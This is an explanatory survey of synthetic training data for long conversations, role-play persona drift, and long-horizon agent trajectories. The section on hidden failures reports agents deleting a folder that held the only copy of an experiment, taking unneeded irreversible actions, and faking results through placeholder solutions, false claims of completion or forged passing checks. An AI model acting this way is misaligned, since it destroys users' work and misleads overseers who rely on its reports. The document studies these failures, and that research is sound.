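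The strongest models of late 2026 might still be able to generate good 500-turn conversations fully automatically. Better models should make fewer mistakes as assistants, but simulating realistic users will probably still require data from people. As a compromise, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from part of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns, which would keep the simulator from drifting far from human behavior. To reach turn 300, though, a developer would need real conversations of about that length, and the LongAlign team complained in 2024 that few existed.

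## Can a model generate long role-play that stays in character?

In role-play, a model speaks as a character that someone has described to it. To stay in character, it has to keep track of what the character knows, wants and sounds like, and what has happened between the character and the user. Suppose the character is a ship's doctor with a dry manner who once let a patient die and has never told anyone. Over forty evenings of conversation, the model has to keep her secret, maintain her manner and remember that the user gave her a compass on the third evening.

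A program can check whether a reply in such a transcript is in French or under 100 words, but not whether this doctor would say it. Even a contradiction may not be a mistake. If she claims on the tenth evening that she has never lost a patient, she may be lying in character, or the model may have lost track of the secret. A confession on the fortieth evening could be an error or the climax of the story. To tell the difference, a verifier has to know the whole history and judge it as a reader would.

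### Short role-play works

In January 2024, the month LongAlign came out, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, introduced Ditto, a method by which a model generates role-play data for itself. They reasoned that a model has already read about thousands of characters in pretraining and only needs practice at speaking as one. The method has four steps:

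1. Collect profiles of 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and its sister database, Wikidata.
2. Have the model write questions that a character could answer, and others that the character shouldn't be able to answer. Harry Potter, for example, shouldn't know how to program a sorting algorithm in Python.
3. Have the model answer each question as the character, with the full profile in its prompt.
4. Replace the profile with a one-line introduction and train the model on the result.

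The third step turns role-play into reading comprehension, which is much easier. The fourth step makes the student recall what the generator could look up, so the training answers can be better than those the model would give unaided. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers written with the profile scored 4.40 out of 10 for knowledge, compared with 3.77 for answers written without it.

In the identity test, GPT-4-Turbo read each conversation and chose the speaker from four candidates. It chose correctly 54% of the time for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen before training and 90% afterward, compared with 80% for GPT-4. Qwen's knowledge score rose from 4.92 to 6.64, still below GPT-4's 7.62. The researchers had removed role-play from Qwen's earlier training, so part of the gain may just be the return of an ability that the ordinary version had.

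They also trained models on data generated by larger and smaller models. A model could learn to keep a consistent identity even from a weaker model's data, and it always scored higher on identity than the data it was trained on. Its knowledge of the characters depended mostly on its own size, and data from a much stronger model added little.

Ditto's conversations averaged about five turns in both training and testing. The generator wrote each reply from only the profile and the current question, so each conversation is a list of separate answers with no shared history to track.

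*OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used invented characters instead. GPT-4o expanded 20,000 one-line descriptions into profiles, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered each of about 102,000 ordinary questions as three different characters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama was then trained on these answers, so the method is distillation. On PersonaGym, a 10,000-question test whose answers GPT-4o graded from 1 to 5, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.45 to 4.52. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 4.48 and 4.53.

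The student had therefore nearly matched GPT-4o before this training. Its score for persona consistency slipped from 4.54 to 4.51. The overall gain came almost entirely from higher scores for speaking style (4.05 to 4.27) and for avoiding toxic replies (4.58 to 4.78). Nearly all the training examples were single questions with single answers, and the test also asked separate questions.

### How quickly do characters drift?

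Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the character it was told to play. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured a simple form of it, using instructions that a program could check. Two copies of a chatbot talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. One might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. To test the first copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and a program estimated whether the answer was in French.

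Across 200 eight-round conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less as the rounds went on, and the decline was significant by the end. It also began to follow its partner's instruction. GPT-3.5 drifted from its instruction as well.

Li and colleagues suspected the way these models use earlier text. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If the instruction is $|s|$ tokens long and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model writes token $t$, the instruction's share of the attention is

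$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}.$$

In the part of LLaMA2-7B that the researchers examined, the instruction's share of the model's attention stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would shrink smoothly as the text grew. The two declines happened together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. But a causal link has some support, because artificially raising the instruction's share gave a better balance between stability and general performance than two other remedies.

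*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer test, in which seven models played eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models ranged from open ones with 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. The character's description stayed in the prompt throughout, and every dialogue fitted easily within the model's input limit.

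The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and they declined faster when the user wanted practical help. The researchers looked for word patterns that distinguished a model's in-character answers from its answers without a character, such as "magnificent" for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. By the last round there were 41% fewer such patterns, with a margin of error of about five points. Drift was smaller in larger models but occurred even in the largest.

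The models mostly drifted back toward their usual assistant style. For example, Gemma 3 played Mary Sibley, a witch from a television drama. When the user asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show, it at first dwelt on the silence and the lingering smell of blood. After 102 rounds, it refused to help, "even for a fictional TV show".

Models can also drift out of the assistant role when they are supposed to stay in it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports drift in conversations of up to 15 turns about therapy or philosophy, but only slight drift in coding and writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models using a coding session of 9,643 steps. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the history with a summary didn't reliably reset them. Neither study involved a fictional character, but the wide differences between models suggest that long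 sessions don't inevitably cause drift.

### What a student learns from a drifting transcript

If a model playing a vampire answers like a polite assistant in round 80, instruction tuning on that transcript teaches the student to do the same when given a vampire's description and 79 rounds of conversation. Unlike the scattered mistakes in GPT-3's self-generated data, drift tends to change every character in the same direction, so tuning would probably strengthen it. Neither Li nor Luz de Araujo trained a student on drifted transcripts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

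A developer could cut each transcript where the drift begins, but that would leave only short ones. The developer could also extend Ditto's trick by reminding the generator of its character before every reply, then deleting the reminders from the training data. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used such reminders when generating conversations with three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also regenerated replies in which a model strayed from its role, but the characters still often contradicted their profiles.

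In one transcript, Deborah, a community liaison from West Virginia, talks to Emilia, who loves the landscape around Duluth. By the third exchange, Emilia is calling herself a community liaison and Deborah is praising Duluth's parks. They then repeat nearly the same sentence to each other. *ACTOR* (2026) includes a similar case with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which two characters who should be discussing the design of a dome instead describe the same handshake in almost the same words. Both examples come from small models, but they show a risk that characters will become alike when one model plays all of them.

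If the character never changes, a developer can train it into the model instead of relying on a prompt. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this with generated data for 11 assistant personas, which were more robust than prompted ones. A general role-play model can't rely on this, because users keep inventing new characters.

### Taking characters from novels

Novelists have already written characters who stay consistent over hundreds of pages. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations from 771 well-known books. The spoken lines come from the books, while Claude inferred some of the actions and private thoughts from context. The researchers then trained two Llama 3.1 models to produce each character's lines, given the scene and what the others had said.

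In the test, each model played every character in a scene from a book for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o compared the model's scene with the original and deducted points for flaws. Three people also scored scenes by seven of the models.

| Model | GPT-4o's score (out of 100) | Human score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CoSER 70B | 59.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.5 | 4.6 |
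| Abab7-preview | 54.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 | 3.1 |

Training on the books raised the 8-billion-parameter model's human score by one point. Including the characters' private thoughts also helped. A version trained without them scored 54.3 with GPT-4o instead of 56.5. In one scene, the larger CoSER model captured the suppressed anger of Cersei Lannister, the queen in *A Game of Thrones*, while GPT-4o and Claude portrayed her as merely arrogant.

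The evidence against generated dialogue is weaker. CoSER cites Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a model tuned on generated dialogue, which scored 54.7, slightly below the 55.5 of the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. But Higgs started from the older Llama 3, and the two models differ in many ways besides the source of their dialogue. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one on generated dialogue and one on human-written dialogue.

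The other characters' lines in a book are also fixed, so none of them changes the subject on a whim or asks for something the author hadn't planned, as real users do. The conversations are short too, averaging 13.2 turns. CoSER compares twelve role-play datasets, and the highest average is 15.8 turns. A novel has the long-range continuity that role-play needs, but much of it is in the narration between scenes, so joining one character's conversations end to end would leave gaps that the student couldn't fill.

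### Rewarding consistency directly

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make characters more consistent. Their model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, played a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy. Untrained models are poor at the last role because a depressed patient tends to become cheerful after a few kind words. A larger Llama judged every line, and the main score for a character with profile $P$ and lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$ was

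$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t),$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge finds that the line fits the profile and 0 if it finds a contradiction.

Training raised this score by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. The score stayed high in conversations of up to 60 lines, counting both speakers. A human evaluation of ten dialogues also showed an improvement.

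The formula compares each line only with the profile, and the judge doesn't see the rest of the conversation. In another transcript, from before the training, Ethan's profile describes a sustainability coordinator at a Wisconsin brewery, but he introduces himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. The judge catches this. Two replies later, though, it approves Ethan's description of his five years at the rescue organization because the line sounds like something an environmentalist would say. It also approves his next two lines about this invented career. Similarly, the ship's doctor could forget the compass without losing any reward, because the gift came after her profile was written.

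The researchers also defined a score that compares each line with the character's earlier ones:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\, \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

A new line fails if it conflicts with any earlier line, because the score is the minimum across those comparisons. This measure comes closer to testing shared history, but Abdulhai and colleagues didn't use it as a reward. It would also penalize a character who lies or changes her mind. They acknowledge that even their main reward may punish justified change. A model can safely get a high reward by saying little that could conflict with anything. Before training, Llama was the least consistent of the three models as a chat partner, but its dialogue was richer.

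### Can a model judge a long role-play?

In the CoSER test, GPT-4o ranked itself first, while the human judges ranked it third. Its preferences between models matched theirs 68.6% of the time. BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap with the original scene, matched them 75.3% of the time, but it can't be used for a new story with no original. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best at 77.5%. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether models could identify which character was speaking in a dialogue. It also found that reasoning ability matters most, and concluded that models were not yet reliable enough to judge role-play.

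Other results are more encouraging but narrower. Abdulhai's judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, more often than the raters agreed with one another, but the raters scored only snippets of dialogue. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found substantial agreement between their judge and one of the researchers on 250 ratings of individual replies. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) collects human comparisons for testing models that score role-play, but two of its three sources are CoSER and a dataset whose conversations average nine turns. None of these results shows whether a judge would detect a remark on the fortieth evening that contradicts one from the third.

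Scoring rules designed for short scenes may also fail on long stories. CoSER's judge starts at 100 and deducts at least five points per flaw. Longer scenes contain more flaws, so CoSER adds back 1.5 points per message. For a 500-message story, that correction would be 750 points.

One alternative is to question the character directly. *SPASM* (2026) asks it the same questions about its worries, feelings and motives at set points in a conversation, then measures how much the answers differ in meaning from the original ones. This works for conversations of any length, but it can't distinguish drift from a change that fits the story. If someone kept an accurate record of past events, a developer could also ask about those, such as who gave the doctor her compass.

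If few of a model's long role-plays are good, generating many and keeping the good ones won't work well without a very reliable judge. Research has also kept to short scenes. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (September 2026) still tests its models in 30-turn conversations, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge.

None of these projects generated a continuous role-play of hundreds of turns or trained a model on one, so they don't directly test LongAlign's claim about long-term role-play. The longest conversations in Abdulhai's training had 60 lines. Luz de Araujo's dialogues passed 100 rounds, but the user's questions came from a fixed list in shuffled order, so the characters had no developing story to remember. Most models in these experiments are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may drift much less.

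## How is training data made for agents that work over many steps?

An agent is a language model that acts, usually by running commands on a computer or calling tools such as a search engine. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next one, and a single task can take hundreds of steps.

Agents have improved a lot since January 2024, when the LongAlign team considered models too poor at long agent tasks to generate training data for those tasks. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores don't show how much of the progress came from generated data, but developers now commonly train smaller agents on trajectories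 that a larger model produced.

A trajectory alternates between observations $o$ and actions $a$:

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T).$$

Suppose an agent has to find out why a shop's nightly backup has stopped working. It opens the log file and reads that the disk is full. It then looks for large files, moves the old ones to an archive and runs the backup again. Training a student model on a record of these steps is instruction tuning applied to actions, so the student learns to copy all of them, including any mistakes.

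### Trying until something works

Judging a long role-play takes a reader who knows the whole story. To judge the backup, a program can restore the saved files and compare them with the originals, however many steps the agent took. Even a generator that usually fails can therefore supply correct examples. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

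$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of a correct trajectory, and 300 attempts give a 95% chance.

The formula is too optimistic when applied to a whole set of tasks, because success rates differ between tasks. A generator with an average yield of 1% may often succeed at a few easy tasks and never at the others. More attempts then mostly produce more examples of tasks it can already do. Someone also has to build each task with a working computer environment and a test, and either can be faulty.

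### Building tasks that take fifty steps

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, describe TerminalHorizon, a system in which models build such tasks automatically. The agents work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The first stage has five steps:

1. A planning agent reviews the existing tasks and picks a kind of professional work that they don't cover.
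2. A research agent reads documentation, code and reports of real problems, then drafts a task.
3. A construction agent writes the instruction, sets up the environment, and adds a reference solution and a hidden test. The test may check only requirements that an agent could discover from the instruction or the environment.
4. A separate agent attempts the task without seeing the solution or the test.
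5. A review compares what this agent did with the work that the task was meant to involve. If the agent could skip some of that work, the construction agent rebuilds the task, and another attempt follows.

The last two steps exist because models tend to do part of the work while setting up the task. In one early task, the agent had to calibrate the signals of a simulated radio telescope. The environment included a tool that did the calculations, so the agent passed by running it. In the rebuilt version, the agent had to write the calculations itself, and revised them after noticing large errors.

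Another task took five rounds of rebuilding to make agents face its difficult step, which is useless for training if they never reach it. The agent had to repair a messaging service after a network fault without losing or duplicating any orders. The first version included a command that repaired the network, after which the service recovered largely by itself. Later versions made it possible for messages to go missing, but in one attempt none did, so the agent had nothing to recover. In the final version, the agent had to find a failed message that was holding up later steps and send it again.

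The second stage extends finished tasks, one of which was to rebuild a photo library from exported files. In the extended version, two copies of the library have changed since they last matched. A photo once rated 5 in both copies is now rated 4 in one and 3 in the other, and the agent has to apply a rule for such conflicts. A further extension adds photos that were archived in one copy and have since been edited in the other.

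The system produced 1,535 tasks from 25 professional fields. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, attempted each task twice and averaged 52.8 turns per attempt. The same model averaged between 3.9 and 15.6 turns on tasks from nine other generation methods, so the longer attempts were due to the tasks.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna select the training runs without telling it which had passed the hidden tests. It rejected runs that depended on leaked answers, broke the rules or ignored feedback, and kept 2,852 of about 3,070 (93%). DeepSeek had passed only half of a sample of 100 tasks. If that sample was typical, nearly half of the runs kept for training had failed.

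The researchers reason that a failed run can still show how to diagnose a fault or recover from a mistake. Keeping failures also prevents the data from being skewed toward easy tasks. But the main experiments don't include a student trained only on successful runs, so they can't show whether the failures helped.

### What the student gained

The student was Qwen3.5-27B, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so this was distillation. It improved on all 12 tests.

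| Test | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Computer work in a terminal | 46.3% | 55.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Computer work in a terminal | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Computer work in a terminal | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench | Deliveries, shops and travel | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench Airline | Customer service | 79.0% | 84.5% |
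| τ²-bench Retail | Customer service | 84.9% | 87.5% |
| MATH-500 | Competition math | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| KOR-Bench Cipher | Codes and ciphers | 90.1% | 91.2% |

The gains on agent tasks matter most. The student had little room to improve on the math tests, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so its gains there amount to one and two problems. The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is more reliable than the one on 2.0, because the starting score for 2.0 comes from figures that Qwen's developer published.

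The trained model also worked for longer. Zou and colleagues gave both versions four research problems and up to 12 hours for each. The original Qwen stopped within an hour and a half on three of them. When it had to combine several 3D scans of a scene, it stopped after 12 minutes because it had scored well on a test it had designed. That test compared the result with only one of the scans, so it missed surfaces visible in the others. The trained model found a similar flaw in its early test, changed the test and used the full 12 hours. It scored higher on all four problems, though each model tried each problem only once.

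Large companies also use one another's models as teachers. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate its collection of terminal trajectories. According to a comparison by Zou and colleagues, NVIDIA trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 490,500 trajectories, and the resulting model scored 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Meta-Task reached 31.8% with the same base model and only 3,200 trajectories. The two projects differed in more than the amount of data, but a large collection evidently doesn't guarantee a better agent.

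### Tools that a model only pretends to run

Building a working environment is slow, so some developers have a model simulate the tools as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with InfTool in *Close the Loop*. A model first merged and clarified 17,713 descriptions of online tools, reducing them to 3,059. Models then played the user, the assistant and the server that runs the tools.

In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks the cost of shipping frozen food from Toronto to Montreal, and the simulated server returns a made-up quote of 450 Canadian dollars. The user's profile gives the shipment's weight as 500, but the user mistakenly asks about 50 kilograms. A real server wouldn't have caught this mistake either, because both weights are valid.

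Multi-turn conversations were much harder to repair than single-turn examples. Models looked for invented tool requests and other false details in both, then tried to correct them. They corrected 88% of the 5,351 they found in single-turn examples but only 12% of the 3,399 in multi-turn conversations, and the researchers had to discard many conversations. The multi-turn conversations averaged just under eight turns, far fewer than in a typical TerminalHorizon run.

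*User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (Cho, Jeong and Park, 2026) uses a task format from Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Each task has a difficulty level and a marking sheet that lists what counts as success, which tools the agent should use and what it should have done by certain points. A model then compares the conversation with the sheet. The problem was that gpt-oss-120b, the model that generated the conversations, was so efficient that it often finished a complex task in one go.

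One way to get longer conversations is to add a simulated user who asks for only one or two things at a time. In one study, this raised the average length from about 13 turns to 22. With another set of tools, the average reached 36, and the longest conversation had 780 turns. But a conversation could contain as many as 20 tasks, and later tasks didn't always depend on earlier ones.

Cho and colleagues also replaced some of the simulated tools with queries to real databases. If the agent changes a customer's address, a real database still has the new address 20 turns later, whereas a model simulating the database has to keep track of it. After training on their data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 22.8% to 42.1% on customer-service tasks for a phone company. It improved by only 3.4 points on retail tasks and not at all on airline tasks.

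### Can an agent learn from its own runs?

The alternative to distillation is bootstrapping, in which a model improves by training on its own successful attempts. InfTool and a chemistry project called Solvent both used some bootstrapping, but they also had help from other models.

InfTool's student repeatedly attempts the generated tasks. If its attempts at a task disagree, the system treats the task as hard and generates more like it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the student for using the right format and matching the tool calls in the generated answer. After five rounds, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 70.9 on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of how accurately models use tools. The abstract gives its starting score as 19.8.

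That comparison greatly exaggerates what the loop achieved. The 19.8 is the base model's score, and Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned version already scored 62.2. Before the loop began, Li and colleagues tuned the base model on examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which raised its score to 65.3. The five rounds added the remaining 5.6 points. A separate Qwen coding model generated data, so that gain didn't come purely from the student's own output. Ordinary tuning on 50,000 generated examples reached 70.4 without the loop, though it used about twice as much data.

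*Solvent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a better example of bootstrapping. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan how to make a molecule. The model works backward, splitting the target into simpler molecules and then splitting those, until a laboratory could buy every ingredient. It has up to five turns to submit routes, and after each submission a program reports which ingredients are in a supplier's catalog.

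A route counts as successful if every branch ends in a chemical that is for sale, every reaction matches a known pattern, and the ingredients contain enough atoms of the key elements to make the product. The table shows average success on four test sets after each stage of training.

| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with earlier training in chemistry | 0.18% |
| Tuned on explanations and runs from stronger models | 6.26% |
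| First round of reinforcement learning | 22.82% |
| Tuned on its own successful runs | 29.19% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 61.86% |

Solvent first learned from stronger models. One wrote about 102,000 explanations of known routes, and the researchers selected 700 successful runs from 17,600 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This training reduced the number of attempts Solvent needed for each success from about 560 to 16, which made learning from its own attempts practical.

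After the first round of reinforcement learning, Solvent generated 400,000 runs. Wang and colleagues removed the failures, scored the remaining runs for the quality and variety of their reasoning, and kept only the best one for each molecule. That left 9,550 runs, or 2.4%. They then used these runs to tune the earlier version of the model that had learned only from the explanations.

This stage added little by itself but seems to have prepared the model for the final stage. When the researchers skipped both this stage and the first round of reinforcement learning, the final stage reached 9.3% on a validation set after 600 updates, compared with 45.7% for the full sequence. Since they removed two stages at once, the result doesn't show how much the model's own runs contributed.

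Too much training on those runs also lowered the final success rate. A model trained on them for three passes started the final stage with a higher success rate than one trained for a single pass, but ended with a lower one, 47.4% against 53.4%. The extra passes made its attempts more alike, which probably left it with fewer new routes to find. The final stage included 2,909 molecules for which none of the model's earlier attempts had worked, so that it didn't train only on what it could already do.

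On the same four test sets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 42.7% of the time, so Solvent outperformed the model that had supplied its first successful runs. This was possible because the catalog and the chemistry checks could confirm that a route was good even if DeepSeek hadn't found it.

But unlike DeepSeek, Solvent was trained on the same checks that later measured its success, so some of its lead may come from learning what the checks accept. Passing the checks also doesn't establish that a route would work in a laboratory, because a reaction can match a known pattern and still produce mostly the wrong substance. Wang and colleagues suggest connecting such models to automated laboratories, which would test the routes directly.

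### How much of a long run is worth copying?

Training on long trajectories takes a lot of compute, so Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured how much the later parts help. They trained four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the same NVIDIA terminal trajectories, with a different cutoff for each copy (roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens). They then ran each copy eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0.

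| Tokens kept | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after recovering from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Training on the first 12,000 tokens of each trajectory worked much better than training on the first 4,000. Agents trained only on the beginnings of trajectories tended to stop too early. The longest version produced 32 more successes than the shortest, and 22 of these came from runs in which something went wrong and the agent fixed it. Examples of this kind of recovery are rare at the start of a trajectory, when little has gone wrong yet.

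The last 4,000 tokens added 15 hours of training but no more successes. The agent's successful runs also grew from an average of 10.8 steps to 12.7. Dang and colleagues explain the plateau as a trade-off: longer examples teach behavior that short ones leave out, but situations vary more late in a task, so the student sees fewer examples of each kind.

They first trained the model on the beginnings of the long trajectories, then calculated the probability it assigned to each continuation and trained it further on the most probable ones. This raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to as many as 126. Using only half of the long continuations still gave 122 successes, and training took 23% less time than it did with the full 16,000-token version.

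A continuation to which the model assigns a high probability is close to what it can already do, which may make it easier to learn from. But selecting for such continuations could also remove the steps the model most needs to learn. The 12,000-token plateau may not apply to larger models. TerminalHorizon's student models had at least 27 billion parameters and trained on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, but Zou and colleagues didn't test shorter cutoffs.

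### What a passing test can hide

A test of the final result can miss damage the agent does along the way. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent trajectories from software engineering, computer use and science. In one, the agent ran out of disk space while building a program, so it deleted the largest folder it could find. The program worked and the run counted as solved, but the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

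AI judges reviewing the trajectories for safety found 65 unsafe actions, none of which was necessary for the task and three-quarters of which were irreversible. The count is rough because two judges disagreed more about safety than about anything else, and even if every action came from a different run, fewer than 3% of runs would be affected. But when a developer trains a student model on a solved run that includes an unsafe action, such as a deletion, the student learns that action along with the useful steps. Reinforcement learning based only on the final result also rewards the unsafe action along with the useful steps.

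Some agents also faked their results by writing placeholder solutions, pretending to have finished or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test to expose it. Training on such runs would teach the student to cheat, so the TerminalHorizon team had a model read every run for prohibited shortcuts.

Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that models are not very good at this kind of reading. People had marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six leading models tried to find it. The best one found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Looking at the end of a run doesn't help much, because 84% of the failed runs in these two fields ended on a step that seemed correct by itself. Deciding whether a run is worth learning from may be easier than finding its first mistake, so TerminalHorizon's filter could be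 better than these figures suggest.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In the software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, probably in part because some tasks were harder than others. Still, after making a mistake, agents went on to solve 72% of software tasks, compared with 19% of computer-use tasks. The researchers credit the feedback in software projects, where a failed test often reveals an error the agent overlooked. Software is therefore a good source of trajectories in which agents recover from mistakes, while in other fields a developer may have to build that feedback into the environment.

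A small model can learn to find mistakes. The researchers trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,904 trajectories with every step labeled as correct or incorrect, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. When Scout chose the best of several runs by the same agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software test, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on a test in biology, a field absent from its training data. A developer could use the same kind of model to choose which runs a student model learns from, but Scout's own training relied on labels that people had checked.

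## What limits how much a model can learn from its own output?

Scout and Solvent both learned from information outside the model. Without that information, self-training is a closed loop, in which every answer, judgement and reward comes from the model being trained. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what a closed loop can achieve.

Let $X$ be the facts that determine which answers are right, and let $Z_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds of training. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the model would reduce one's uncertainty about $X$. In each round, the model writes a dataset $D_t$, and training on that dataset produces the next model:

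$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}.$$

The new model learns about $X$ only through the dataset, and the dataset reflects $X$ only through the old model. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to this chain:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

The proof is short. One can add up what the two models together reveal about $X$ in either order:

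$$I(X;Z_t) + I(X;Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t) = I(X;Z_{t+1}) + I(X;Z_t\mid Z_{t+1}).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because the new model gives no information about $X$ beyond what the old one holds. The last term can't be negative, so the new model holds at most as much information about $X$ as the old one.

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin last year, and the best guess one could extract from a model about the result has a 90% chance of being right. A student that learns only from what the model writes about the toss can't beat 90%, however many pages the model writes. Random sampling makes the pages more varied but adds no information about the result.

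Li and colleagues conclude that a model trained in a closed loop will usually get worse, since each round loses a little information. But the inequality limits the information in a model, not its test scores. GPT-3 scored much higher after training on its own answers, largely because it became better at using the information it already had.

### What an outside check adds

If a signal $S$ from outside the loop also influences training, the limit becomes

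$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t).$$

The extra term is the information the signal provides about $X$ beyond what the model already contains. A test suite can provide such information even when the model wrote every candidate program, because the results show which programs work.

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If an attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the result carries at most 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. This is another problem with hard tasks, besides the difficulty of filtering out bad examples when few are good.

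The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe, without giving figures, an experiment in which a judge model inferred what a user wanted and decided whether a reply provided it. They repeatedly trained the judge on its own verdicts while keeping the replies the same. It accepted fewer replies each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, though each criticism seemed plausible by itself.

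They count a frozen judge as an outside signal because it can't drift in this way. But a frozen copy of the starting model contains no information that the starting model lacked. It can preserve information that later rounds would lose, but it can't make the model better than it was at the start.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering a model's output with an independent verifier brings early gains, but that over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's knowledge, so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. The paper leaves the behavior of verifiers in large language models to future work.

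### What computation adds

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, answer the inequality differently. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out every good strategy from the rules of chess, so by this standard AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, gained no information. But for an observer with limited computing power, having the rules is very different from having a superhuman player.

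They propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. For data $X$, consider all programs $P$ that can model the data within time $T$, and choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the program's length, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data given the program. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and the second term measures what still looks random.

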